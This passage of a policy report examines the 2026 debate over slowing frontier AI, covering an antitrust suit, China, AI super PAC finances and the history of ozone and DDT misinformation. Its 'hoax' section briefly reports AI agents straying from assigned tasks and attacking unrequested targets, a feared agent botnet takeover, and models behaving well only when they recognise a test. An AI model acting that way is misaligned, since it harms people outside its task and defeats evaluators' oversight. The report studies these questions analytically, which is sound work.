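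The case is still at an early stage. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoke arbitration, a private alternative to court. On 27 October, the subscribers asked the judge to refuse (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that the judge had denied SpaceXAI's bid to split off. That ruling does not settle whether the companies broke the law, and the court seems not to have decided that question by early December.

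A victory for the subscribers would rule out private agreements, but the campaign for a slowdown could still pursue legislation, which Amodei was already asking for by November.

### Would a slowdown entrench the leaders?

David Bellamy's argument that a freeze would preserve the leaders' head start is strongest against a private agreement among the four largest laboratories. As Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, pointed out, these laboratories would choose the limits, and they already have the most computing power, money and customers. Amodei gave the critics some support in his first essay, where he wrote that coordination would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Dorsey replied that "preserving a company's commercial advantage is not a safety objective".

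Amodei's proposed law would apply only to frontier companies, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. If such a rule halved the leading company's speed for a year, a smaller developer that started six months behind would catch up, because the leader would make six months' worth of progress while the smaller developer made twelve.

The example assumes that the smaller developer can advance without copying the leader, which may be too generous. Once the smaller developer caught up, the law would apply to it too, and it would have to pay for tests and evaluators with less revenue than the leader has. So the law would make it easier to catch up than to overtake. This may explain why Nikesh Arora, who runs Palo Alto Networks, predicted that coordination would give open-source AI an advantage, while Bellamy, who works on open-source AI, feared the reverse. Arora's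 prediction fits limits that only the leaders follow, while Bellamy was talking about a freeze that applied to everyone.

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the second essay, reports another version of the argument from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil. He said that companies with armies of lawyers would end up writing the rules, and that Amodei said nothing about how to control the officials who could shut a model down. The second claim is too strong, because Amodei asked for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. But a defined process doesn't by itself stop an agency from favouring the companies it deals with every week.

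Knowing the scope of an actual rule would settle part of this dispute, and measurements could settle more. The critics would be right if the gap between the best model under the rule and the best one outside it stayed the same or widened, and fewer new companies reached the frontier. If the gap shrank, the rule would have reduced the leaders' advantage.

### Would China overtake?

Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". A narrower, stronger version of his argument is that the United States can slow its own companies but not China's. If AI brings military power, a country that slows down alone will be weaker and have less influence over how anyone uses the technology. The American lead is already small. Amodei himself estimates, according to Freedom Bunker, that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

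The most thorough reply is *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), by a law professor at Peking University. It answers a broader claim, that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. Abiri rejects three assumptions behind this claim. The first is that a lead lasts. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in 13 months, and concludes that a temporary lead is not worth a permanent loss of safety. The second is that rules slow companies down a great deal. He replies that good rules often help innovation by reducing uncertainty. The third is that winning makes a country safer. He argues that racing without safeguards spreads tools for disinformation and biological weapons, and may end with systems that neither country can control.

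His point about short leads can also be used against him, because a delay of a few months may be enough to lose a lead that lasts only months. Even a brief lead may be worth having if AI speeds up the development of the next AI, because the country in front could then pull further ahead. His point about innovation is reasonable when applied to an audit, but it doesn't support a slowdown, which is meant to slow progress. In addition, much of the research on regulation and innovation that he draws on concerns environmental rules.

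Abiri's best argument is that a country gains nothing by being the first to lose control of its own AI. But if China builds the same system anyway, America's restraint does not remove the danger, so the argument supports a joint slowdown much better than one by America alone.

Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much longer slowdown than Amodei does. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives the group's median estimates for a 60 to 90-day waiting period from January 2027. It would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Amodei estimates the lead over China at six to twelve months, so a two-month delay would use up between a sixth and a third of it, and a five-month delay could use up most of it. These model-based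 estimates are highly uncertain, but they suggest that the waiting period alone would not give China the lead, while a slowdown of several years would, unless China joined it.

Beijing's first response was discouraging. A foreign ministry spokesman condemned "fearmongering", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. China Daily, a state newspaper, compared the plan to a club that had drafted its rules before announcing the guest list. That complaint is about being excluded, which leaves some room for a deal. But Amodei also wants to keep limits on selling advanced chips to China, partly so that America can slow down without losing its lead, and those limits give Beijing a reason to refuse.

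To resolve the dispute, governments would need to know whether inspectors can detect a secret training run, whether China would let them in, and whether a lead of a few months brings any lasting military advantage. Amodei would accept a deal with China only if it were fully verifiable or so limited that cheating would not be a mortal threat. The incident hotline that the two governments have since announced is useful for emergencies, but it cannot be used to verify how fast anyone's research is moving.

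### Is the danger a hoax?

A hoax is a deliberate deception, so the claim needs evidence that people who warn of catastrophe don't believe it. Amodei has commercial reasons to make his product sound powerful. But more than 1,000 employees signed the July letter, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and told the BBC there was a strong chance everyone could die if development did not slow. They may be wrong, but it is hard to believe they are all pretending. Internal messages in which executives dismissed their own warnings would support the claim. The antitrust suit might reveal such messages, if they exist.

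The claim is much stronger without the accusation of lying. No AI has taken over anything, and Amodei concedes that the incident that most alarmed him hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He presents this as a worry and gives no calculation for the date or the cost. Eminent scientists have also been too pessimistic before, as the biologists who paused their gene-splicing experiments in 1974 seem to have been.

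The incidents do show that developers can't always keep their agents to the task they set. Amodei's argument that this could lead to catastrophe assumes that models will become much more capable while remaining about as prone to misbehave. The pace of recent progress makes greater capability likely. Whether the misbehaviour will continue is uncertain, but evaluators could test this by giving successive models the same tasks and counting how often each one attacks something it was not asked to attack. If the rate fell towards zero as models improved, a slowdown would be much harder to justify, but if it held steady or rose, "hoax" would be a reckless description. The evaluators would need independence and good access, since a capable model might behave well only because it recognised the test.

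Trump's two arguments can both be true, incidentally. AI could be a powerful weapon in China's hands without ever escaping human control.

### When the company that asks for a rule stands to gain

Arora called Anthropic's campaign for a slowdown a "ninja move". In Yandle's account of Sunday closing laws, the bootleggers could leave the moral case to the Baptists, but Anthropic makes the moral case itself while competing with the companies it wants to slow. Its opponents therefore don't have to look for a hidden beneficiary.

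Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion piece on a conservative site, argues entirely from suspicion. It opens by telling readers that they are not cynical enough, then claims that Amodei's regulators and auditors would come from a network that Anthropic and its allies control. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares some of this suspicion. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public while telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. But Karpf also thinks that an unregulated race is likely to produce the worst outcomes, and he objects to letting the industry police itself. His suspicion therefore leads him to want regulation that Amodei does not control, while Hot Air only attacks the regulation Amodei proposes.

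Suspicion is most useful when it leads to questions that someone can answer, such as who chooses the evaluators, who pays them, and whether they may have financial ties to the company they inspect. The answers would matter even if Amodei's motives were pure. His proposal that government agencies or licensed organisations test the models partly addresses these questions, provided that the licences forbid such ties.

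Anthropic fits the description of a bootlegger only in part. A waiting period would restrain OpenAI and Google, the rivals best placed to overtake it. But Amodei also wants to exempt smaller companies, keep developers liable for damage, and let states pass stricter rules than the federal government. A company that wanted only to protect its business would probably have asked for one mild national law. Anthropic also delayed its next model before any law required it, though Lifland's group estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

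### Critics who want more than Amodei does

Many of the people most worried about AI don't want Amodei's law, or want it only as a start, unlike Yandle's Baptists, who wanted the same law as the bootleggers. Lifland supports the risk assessments, audits and evaluators but thinks making the danger very small would take many years of slower progress. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China that America was serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would have America resume as slowly as it could without losing.

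In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects to Anthropic's whole strategy. Amodei hopes to lead a "race to the top", in which one company's good safety practices push others to adopt them. He admits that staying in front also speeds up the field. thezvi considers the standard at the top "woefully inadequate", so he sees little benefit in racing towards it.

Four non-profit groups, including Public Citizen, sought a more drastic remedy on 12 November, when they sued the companies in the antitrust case, along with Meta, to stop them from developing or releasing new models. According to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*, the groups argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's property, including their computers, in breach of California's law on unfair competition. An order would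 weaken the five companies' market position, not entrench it, because every smaller developer could carry on. Every developer in China could carry on too, so Trump's objection is far stronger against this suit than against a 90-day wait.

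## Financial records: who pays for the campaigns

The Leading the Future network and its pro-regulation rival, Public First, fought over AI policy in the 2026 elections. Their super PACs must tell the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which oversees American campaign finance, who gives them money and which candidates they spend it on. But each network also runs a nonprofit that can keep its donors' names private.

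### What the public can see

The most useful entries in the FEC's records are independent expenditures. These are payments for advertisements, leaflets or text messages that support or oppose a named candidate and are not coordinated with a campaign. Super PACs report this spending within a day or two but disclose their donors less often, so a super PAC formed just before an election can spend millions of dollars before it has to name its donors.

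Donors who want privacy can give to a 501(c)(4), a kind of nonprofit that may campaign in elections as long as this isn't most of its work. Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* explains that such a group leaves a record when it buys federal campaign advertisements or gives to a super PAC. But the super PAC reports the nonprofit as its donor, and the nonprofit's own donors stay anonymous.

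Companies that lobby Congress or federal agencies file separate quarterly reports. These list the amount spent, the bills discussed and the lobbyists' names, but not which side the company took. Two companies that each spent $1 million, one arguing for annual audits and the other against them, could file almost identical reports.

### Leading the Future

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with $100 million promised, according to Fortune (2025). Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) shows that its main committee had received $50.1 million from four people and one company by the end of 2025. Marc Andreessen, Benjamin Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each, and Perplexity, the AI search company, gave $100,000. The report lists no small donations.

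The network claimed more than $125 million for 2025, a figure Fox News repeated, but federal filings record little more than $50 million. The rest may have been pledges, or gifts to the nonprofit or to state committees, but the filings don't show which.

Andreessen and Horowitz gave another $25 million in February 2026. By late November, Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* put the network's receipts at $80.8 million, but this seems to count $5 million twice, once when the main committee received it and again when the committee passed it to an affiliate. Outside donors therefore gave closer to $76 million.

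The main committee passes money to Think Big, which spends on Democratic races, and to American Mission, which supports Republicans. Building the Future, a late addition, backs candidates who favour data centres. The nonprofit arm, Build American AI, runs issue campaigns against stricter regulation and organises supporters. It received $500,000 from the main committee in 2025 and doesn't have to name its other donors.

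The public also cannot easily see who makes the advertisements. In May the Campaign Legal Center, which favours tighter rules on political money, complained to the FEC that Think Big and American Mission were hiding payments behind shell companies. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026), the complaint alleges that each sent over 90 per cent of its spending to two Delaware corporations that share a registration date and use mail centres as addresses. If the allegation is true, the public can still see who gave the money and which candidates it helped, but not which firms did the work.

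Leading the Future copied its method from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Fairshake spent so much against a few hostile candidates that others noticed, and it supported friendly candidates in both parties. The Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* reports that in 2024 Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democratic Senate candidate in California, and $40 million to help unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Andreessen and Horowitz fund both groups, and the strategist Josh Vlasto works for both.

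Doug Calidas, who works for an AI safety group, told the newspaper that politicians in both parties feared a repeat. That fear could help the industry more than winning any single seat, because it could keep politicians from introducing bills the industry would otherwise have to fight. The effect is very hard to measure because those bills never appear.

The method also explains why the advertisements often leave out AI. Leading the Future needs the politicians it helps elect to be grateful, or the defeats of those it opposes to warn others. It doesn't need voters to agree with it about AI, and mentioning AI could put them off, since many want more regulation. In Texas, it praised Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior" who would lower everyday costs. His primary victory therefore isn't evidence of whether Texans accept the industry's case against state AI laws.

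### Public First

Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, lead Public First. Carson told the Los Angeles Times that because Leading the Future was trying to repeat the crypto campaign, "we have to engage". In Meyer and Staggenborg's terms, the safety side was the countermovement in this case.

The network resembles its rival, with one super PAC for Democrats (Jobs and Democracy), another for Republicans (Defending Our Values), a bipartisan one, and a nonprofit called Public First Action. Its largest known donor is Anthropic, which pledged $20 million in February 2026. On 30 June, Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given nothing more, which made its share a quarter of the total the group claimed. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) cites a report of another $20 million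 from Anthropic in July. That would bring Anthropic's share to about 40 per cent if the total rose to $100 million, or to half, as Scripps News reported, if the total stayed at $80 million.

Sledge also reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending its gift on elections. This restriction matters less than it might seem, because the nonprofit can use Anthropic's money for polling and education and spend other donors' money on campaigns. A large restricted gift may even let the nonprofit spend more on elections, since a 501(c)(4) must devote most of its activity to non-election work.

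The super PACs' own records list few individual donors. Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) show that the two committees raised about $29 million by the end of September, about $23 million of it from the nonprofit Public First Action. Amodei gave the network $1 million, and Jan Leike, who works at Anthropic, gave $100,000 to each committee. Leading the Future's super PACs are more open, since most of their money came from people listed by name. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised Public First Action for sending anonymous money to super PACs, which otherwise have to disclose their donors.

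### The Bores primary

The most expensive test of the crypto method was in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, where Jerry Nadler was retiring. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI.

Think Big attacked Bores from the left. Its advertisements criticised him for having worked at Palantir, a data company with contracts from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency carrying out President Trump's immigration crackdown. Bores replied that he had left Palantir because of its work for ICE, and pointed out that one of Palantir's founders, Joe Lonsdale, had donated to Leading the Future.

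Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) puts the spending against Bores at $8.16 million. Sledge counted $21.3 million from the two networks, which leaves about $13.1 million in his favour. NDTV Profit puts Public First's spending for him at $15 million, perhaps because it includes costs besides independent expenditures. On either figure, Bores had much more AI money behind him than against him. Miller and colleagues write that the technology industry's money buried him, but they leave out the money spent on his side.

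Bores lost on 23 June. HR NEWS reported that, with 85 per cent of the vote counted, Micah Lasher had 39.1 per cent, Bores 35 and Jack Schlossberg 11. Nadler, the governor and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg supported Lasher, and a super PAC backed by Bloomberg spent $10 million on him. Including that $10 million, outside groups spent about $18 million to defeat Bores and $13 million to elect him.

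One primary isn't enough to establish how Think Big's advertisements affected the result. The margin was four points, so the advertisements may have decided the race. But Lasher might have won without them because of his other advantages, and many observers thought the attacks helped Bores by letting him run against the AI industry.

### The Senate seat in South Carolina

In the general election, Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, than on any other candidate. Trump won the state by 18 points in 2024. NDTV Profit puts the group's spending on her at $4.1 million, Miller and colleagues at $4.8 million, and Citation Needed's later tally of FEC records at $5.2 million. Some counts probably missed spending that the committees reported late.

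About half of the money came from Building the Future, which started advertising only in mid-October. Transformer's *Building the Future* (2026) lists no receipts for it up to 30 September, so the page shows what it spent but not who paid.

Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who promised more protection for children online. The result doesn't establish Carson's conclusion that supporting data centres can't help a candidate, because Republicans lost across the country that night and Graham was already in trouble when most of the money arrived.

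### What the networks spent, and who won

The table combines FEC data, as trackers collected it in late November and early December, with NDTV Profit's count of candidates from 7 November.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Independent expenditures in FEC data | $37.3 million | $26.4 million (its two party committees) |
| Total spending as NDTV Profit reported it | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own account |
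| Candidates backed for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races still uncalled | 10 |
| Spending on the Bores primary | $8.2 million against him | About $13.1 million for him |

The FEC data show Leading the Future spending more than Public First, while the larger totals show the reverse. The FEC figures agree well with one another. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* cites a count that Leading the Future spent $27.4 million on primaries. Subtracting that from Sledge's total for both networks leaves about $23 million for Public First, which is most of the $26.4 million in its committees' records.

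The larger totals probably include spending that doesn't count as a federal independent expenditure, such as staff, general advertising about AI, state elections and gifts to other groups. For example, Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, and Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida. These sums account for only a small part of the gaps, which are about $17 million for Leading the Future and $37 million for Public First.

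Totals for "the AI industry" can also combine money from opposing sides. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors, but this includes Anthropic's money for the side that wants more regulation, so the whole sum does not measure spending against AI safety rules. Both networks were also much smaller than Elon Musk's contribution of more than $445 million to the election.

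Leading the Future backed 48 candidates and 41 of them won, but it could have done as well if its money had no effect. If 40 of the candidates each had a 98 per cent chance of winning without its help, and the other eight had an even chance, we would expect about 43 to win.

The network favoured safe candidates. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on the general election, with only 31 per cent going to competitive races. In Texas it spent $747,550 on Gober and $511,025 on another candidate, Steinmann. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* notes that both won outright in primaries that were never close. Most of the network's candidates in competitive races lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*.

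Win rates also depend heavily on party. In PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026), all of the general-election money from WinSenate, a Democratic super PAC, backed winners, compared with 3 per cent for its Republican counterpart, SLF PAC. 2026 was a bad year for Republicans, so SLF PAC's low rate is not evidence that its advertisements drove voters away. Several of Public First's losing candidates were also Republicans, which makes its lower success rate equally weak evidence that its money was wasted. To measure the effect of either network's money, researchers would need to compare its races with similar ones where it spent nothing.

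Donors can still benefit from supporting a candidate who is certain to win, because that legislator may later take their calls. This access matters more to people who want to block a bill than to those who want to pass one, since blocking it may require persuading only a few senators. But financial support doesn't guarantee agreement. Donalds later backed state AI rules that the network's funders oppose, and Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails.

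### Lobbying and public comments

Elections are only one way to influence regulation. In 2024 Kevin Wei and three co-authors interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how companies might capture regulation, or bend it to their own interests. Most of the experts named agenda-setting, which is influence over which issues officials take up, and direct advocacy. The interviews collected informed opinions and did not measure influence, and they took place before either super PAC network existed.

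Federal agencies also ask the public for comments on possible rules. One worry is "information capture", where companies overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can match. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues tested whether this happens in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026). They collected comments on 40 federal requests about AI, used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked its output against documents they had labelled by hand.

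Tran and colleagues analysed 2,664 comments and found that businesses cited less evidence than other groups in comments of the same length. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. Every group cited its own work, though a small cluster of organisations accounted for more than half of these self-citations. The study found little support for the idea that companies can capture regulation through the information they supply in public comments alone.

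This is good evidence against one version of the capture theory, but it doesn't show that business has little influence. A company may supply its own useful data without citing anything, and can also meet officials in private. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research on federal rules in general, finding that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence on the final text.

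We also can't tell from the study whether the opposition is popular or manufactured. Tran and colleagues removed comments shorter than two pages, including more than 8,000 from individuals, as well as mass campaigns of identical or nearly identical letters. That was sensible for a study of evidence, but a popular revolt or a paid letter-writing campaign would mostly show up in the comments they removed.

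### A movement, astroturf or a lobby?

Leading the Future's filings show no small gifts for 2025, though they would list many if ordinary citizens were paying for the opposition to AI restrictions. Four people gave almost all the money the network's super PACs have reported since it began, which makes it close to what Olson called a "privileged" group. Leading the Future is best described as an ordinary industry lobby with unusually few donors.

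Most of the network's work isn't astroturf, because its super PACs name their main donors and it says openly that it wants lighter regulation. Bores said this openness helped him. Build American AI comes closer to astroturf. Citation Needed reports that it does "grassroots" organising and presents the effort as having broad public support, while most of its funding remains unknown. To call it astroturf with confidence, we would need to know whether it recruits the people it presents as supporters and whether it tells the public who pays for this.

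Public First depends heavily on one AI company and on donors it doesn't have to name, so it isn't a popular movement in financial terms either, however many voters agree with it. FEC records also don't cover unpaid activity on either side, such as posting in favour of effective accelerationism every evening or writing to a senator about the risk of extinction.

A lobby with so few donors can lose much of its funding if one of them changes his mind. After the Bores primary, OpenAI's employees objected so strongly to Brockman's support for Leading the Future that he withdrew a planned $25 million donation. That was about a third of what the group's super PACs had reported receiving from outside donors.

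## Media studies: news, talk radio, podcasts and hearings

Donors have to pay for super PAC advertisements, but broadcasters, columnists and podcast hosts can spread an argument against restrictions for free and keep repeating it after experts have refuted it. American media did this with two environmental claims, one about volcanoes and the ozone layer and one about the insecticide DDT. Scientists and historians have traced how both claims spread, but hardly anyone has yet done the same for claims about AI.

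### Volcanoes and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, carry chlorine into the stratosphere, where it destroys the ozone that blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and in 1992 the United States decided to stop making them by the end of 1995. Opponents argued that volcanoes release far more chlorine than industry does, and that a ban would therefore achieve nothing.

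Their numbers came from estimates that the volcanologist David Johnston published in *Science* in 1980 for a then-recent eruption and a prehistoric one. Gavin (2016) traced 35 years of retellings of those estimates in *The Volcano Gambit*, written for RealClimate, a site run by climate scientists.

| When | Who | Eruption | Claimed release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Johnston | Augustine, Alaska, 1976 | Chlorine equal to 17 to 36 per cent of a year's industrial production in fluorocarbons |
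| 1980 | Johnston | Long Valley, California, 700,000 years ago | 570 times a year's production |
| 1990 | Dixy Lee Ray, former governor of Washington state | Augustine | 570 times a year's production |
| 1992 | Rush Limbaugh, radio host, on television | Pinatubo, Philippines, 1991 | 570 times a year's production |
| By 1993 | Limbaugh, in a book | Pinatubo | Over 1,000 times all the fluorocarbons ever made |
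| 2004 | Jude Wanniski, commentator | Mount St Helens, 1980 | More greenhouse gas than humans since the industrial revolution |
| 2015 | Mike Huckabee, former governor of Arkansas | Any volcano, "in one blast" | More carbon dioxide than 100 years of human activity |

Ray used the chlorine figure from a prehistoric eruption for Augustine's 1976 eruption, exaggerating the amount by a factor of about 1,600 to 3,400. Limbaugh, who had the most popular talk show on American radio, named her book as his source and praised its footnotes.

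Even correct figures would not have supported the conclusion. Volcanoes emit chlorine mostly as hydrogen chloride, which dissolves in water, so rain soon washes it out. CFCs don't dissolve and can last for decades. According to the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, measurements of hydrogen chloride in the stratosphere hardly changed after Pinatubo erupted. Particles formed from the eruption's sulphur did thin the ozone layer for a year or two, but they did so by helping the chlorine from CFCs destroy more ozone, which is a reason to have fewer CFCs in the air.

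Gary Taubes's report *The ozone backlash* (1993), also in *Science*, described ozone researchers who faced public attacks everywhere they went while the evidence for their theory grew stronger. Limbaugh regularly called the theory a hoax. *The Wall Street Journal* and *National Review* ran commentaries against it by the physicist Fred Singer, and *Omni*, which had a circulation of more than a million, presented ozone research as a political scam. Sports Illustrated's *Garbage Time* (1993) noted that the articles answering the critics had appeared in publications that only specialists read.

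Singer himself gave up the volcano argument. Paul and Anne Ehrlich's *Betrayal of Science and Reason* (1996) quotes him telling *Science* in 1993 that published data had convinced him CFCs were the main source of chlorine in the stratosphere. But he kept opposing the phase-out for other reasons, and in 1995 he told Congress that there was no scientific consensus on ozone depletion.

By then two Republicans had taken the dispute to the House of Representatives. Tom DeLay of Texas, the majority whip, introduced *H.R. 475* (1995), a one-sentence bill to repeal the Clean Air Act's entire section on protecting the ozone layer. John Doolittle of California wanted to postpone the end of CFC production to 2000 and told a subcommittee that the evidence did not justify the earlier date, according to Down To Earth.

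The subcommittee discussed both bills on 20 September 1995. Its chairman, Dana Rohrabacher, wanted to "hear from both sides equally", according to the American Institute of Physics' *Representatives Question Science Behind CFC Phaseout* (1995). Singer and the astrophysicist Sallie Baliunas questioned the science, and Robert Watson and Daniel Albritton defended it. Watson spoke for international assessments that hundreds of scientists had written and reviewed, while Baliunas had never published a refereed paper on stratospheric ozone, according to a chemist's letter reproduced in Quiggin's *Junk science on ozone* (2003). A spectator who only counted witnesses would have thought that scientists were evenly split. When a member asked Doolittle why he ignored the reviewed research, he refused to get involved in "peer-review mumbo-jumbo", according to the Government Accountability Project, whose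 account comes from a former committee employee who opposed the bills.

The critics had one reasonable complaint. In February 1992 NASA warned in a press release that an ozone hole might open over the Northern Hemisphere, and the critics said this scare had led Washington to bring the phase-out forward. Watson replied that the release contained no error and that a press release was unlikely to have swayed the international scientific community. He may have been right about the scientists, but politicians set the date, and news coverage could have influenced them.

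The bills failed. In October the chemists who had first linked CFCs to ozone loss shared a Nobel Prize, and Quiggin credits the prize with ending the attempt. The timing fits, but the bills may have failed because repeal would have helped very few firms. Kevin Fay, who represented 250 companies that made or used CFCs, told the hearing that industry accepted the science and was already replacing the chemicals.

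Fay's testimony also suggests that weak arguments can last without industry money. His members had changed their minds after taking part in the 1986 international assessment, yet Limbaugh was still calling ozone depletion a hoax years later. He had a large audience that enjoyed hearing environmentalists mocked, so he didn't need chemical companies to pay him. Others later adapted the volcano claim to climate change. In 2009, Rohrabacher falsely said that one huge volcano could emit more carbon dioxide than all the people in the world.

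### DDT and malaria

The claim about DDT has lasted at least as long. Its strongest form is that the American writer Rachel Carson caused a worldwide ban on the insecticide with her 1962 book *Silent Spring*, and that millions of people died of malaria as a result.

There was no such ban. The 1972 order that ended most American use of DDT exempted public health uses and exports, as EPA's *DDT Ban Takes Effect* (1972) stated. The Stockholm Convention, a 2001 treaty, also let countries keep using DDT against disease. Carson, who died eight years before the American order, had warned about overuse, partly because insects would become resistant.

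Sri Lanka shows why resistance to insecticides matters. Its malaria cases fell from millions after the Second World War to 29 in 1964, and the government stopped spraying DDT. About half a million people caught the disease in 1968 and 1969. The government resumed spraying, but farmers had used so much DDT that many mosquitoes had become resistant, and in the mid-1970s the country had to switch to another insecticide, according to a 2008 account in Prospect by the economist John Quiggin and the computer scientist Tim Lambert. *Malaria resurgence* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2012) reviewed past cases in which the disease came back. According to *Relegating malaria resurgences to history* (Newman, 2012), the great majority resulted at least partly from weaker control programmes, most often because money ran short.

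A more careful version of the claim is harder to dismiss. In Prospect's *DDT works* (2008), the campaigner Roger Bate argued that permission to use DDT meant little to poor countries if nobody would pay for it. He wrote that no aid agency was buying it, that the World Bank and the American government discouraged its use, and that several large environmental groups had demanded a total ban by 2007. Quiggin and Lambert concede part of this, quoting a World Health Organization official who said donors sometimes refused DDT even where it was the best option. So environmental pressure probably led to some deaths, though nobody has shown how many. Bate put the number in the millions but said in the same sentence that it was impossible to know.

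Bate's opponents also made arguments with faults. Quiggin and Lambert said that nobody had ever used the American public health exemption, and Bate replied that several western states had used DDT against fleas that carried plague. Quiggin and Lambert also called him a tobacco lobbyist, which would not refute his argument even if true. Bate admitted asking the cigarette company Philip Morris to fund a DDT campaign, but said the company never answered.

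The crude version spread through novels, newspapers and websites. A character in Michael Crichton's thriller *State of Fear* (2004) says that banning DDT "killed more people than Hitler", and Salon (2007) traced the theme from Crichton and Senator Tom Coburn to a science column in *The New York Times*. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, put up a website that blamed Carson and showed photographs of African children who had died of malaria.

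In 2017 Paul Offit, a paediatrician known for defending vaccines against misinformation, repeated the charge against Rachel Carson in a Daily Beast article, *How Rachel Carson Cost Millions of People Their Lives*. He reasoned that an author who said DDT caused leukaemia could expect nothing less than a total ban, but the American ban was not total. Quiggin (2017), in *A double disaster for science and public health*, called the charge one of the most thoroughly killed "zombies". Offit's article shows that people who are careful about evidence in their own field can still believe a claim they have heard often enough from sources they trust.

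In *How to make a villain*, a history of the attacks on Carson, Hecht found that her critics changed their case over 50 years. In the 1960s they mostly defended modern science against her ecological ideas. Later critics, who mostly disliked regulation, played down ecology and concentrated on malaria. Hecht argues that Carson's role as a villain has outlasted any particular error her critics accused her of. If he is right, answering particular accusations won't do much, because people who dislike environmental regulation will still want an example of the harm it does.

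### When balance misleads

Rohrabacher's hearing was an example of false balance, which means giving two positions equal space when the evidence strongly favours one. Quoting both sides protects reporters from accusations of bias, and on a tight deadline it is much easier than working out who is right.

The best-known measurement comes from Maxwell and Jules Boykoff's 2004 paper *Balance as Bias*, which sampled 636 articles about global warming printed in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. Of the relevant articles, 53 per cent gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural variation explains it. Another 35 per cent reported both but emphasised the human contribution, as most climate scientists did. The study measured what newspapers printed, so it can't show what readers came to believe. Newspapers have also improved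 since then, and a later study of 17 newspapers in five countries found that about 90 per cent of articles from 2005 to 2019 represented the science accurately.

In 2019 Alexander Petersen and two co-authors compared 386 prominent people who reject mainstream climate science with 386 highly cited climate scientists. Across roughly 100,000 media articles, the contrarians appeared in 49 per cent more than the scientists did. In 30 mainstream outlets the two groups appeared almost equally often, so most of the difference came from elsewhere, such as blogs and partisan sites. The method probably exaggerated the gap, because the researchers drew the contrarians from lists of people known for public argument and chose the scientists for their research. An appearance could also mean that the reporter was criticising the person.

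Television and radio producers have another reason to pair guests with opposing views, because a quarrel holds an audience better than a discussion between people who mostly agree. For a debate on AI, a producer might invite someone who expects extinction and someone who thinks all regulation is foolish. A guest who supports annual audits but opposes a pause would make duller television, although many people hold views like that.

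The climate studies only partly apply to AI. Climate scientists largely agree that humans are warming the planet, but AI researchers disagree widely about the chance of a catastrophe, so a reporter who quotes both sides on that question is describing the field fairly. Quoting both sides is less useful when anyone can look up the disputed fact. An article that quoted one person saying SB 1047 would jail developers for honest mistakes, and another denying it, would have been balanced but of little help to readers, because the reporter could have checked the claim by reading the bill.

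### Talk radio and what it does to listeners

Limbaugh's listeners heard him for up to three hours a day, and most heard far less from atmospheric chemists. In *Echo Chamber* (2008), Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella studied his show along with Fox News and the opinion pages of *The Wall Street Journal*. They argued that these outlets gave their audiences both arguments against political opponents and reasons to distrust other news sources. Once a host has convinced listeners that mainstream scientists are political activists, they can easily dismiss a correction in *Science*.

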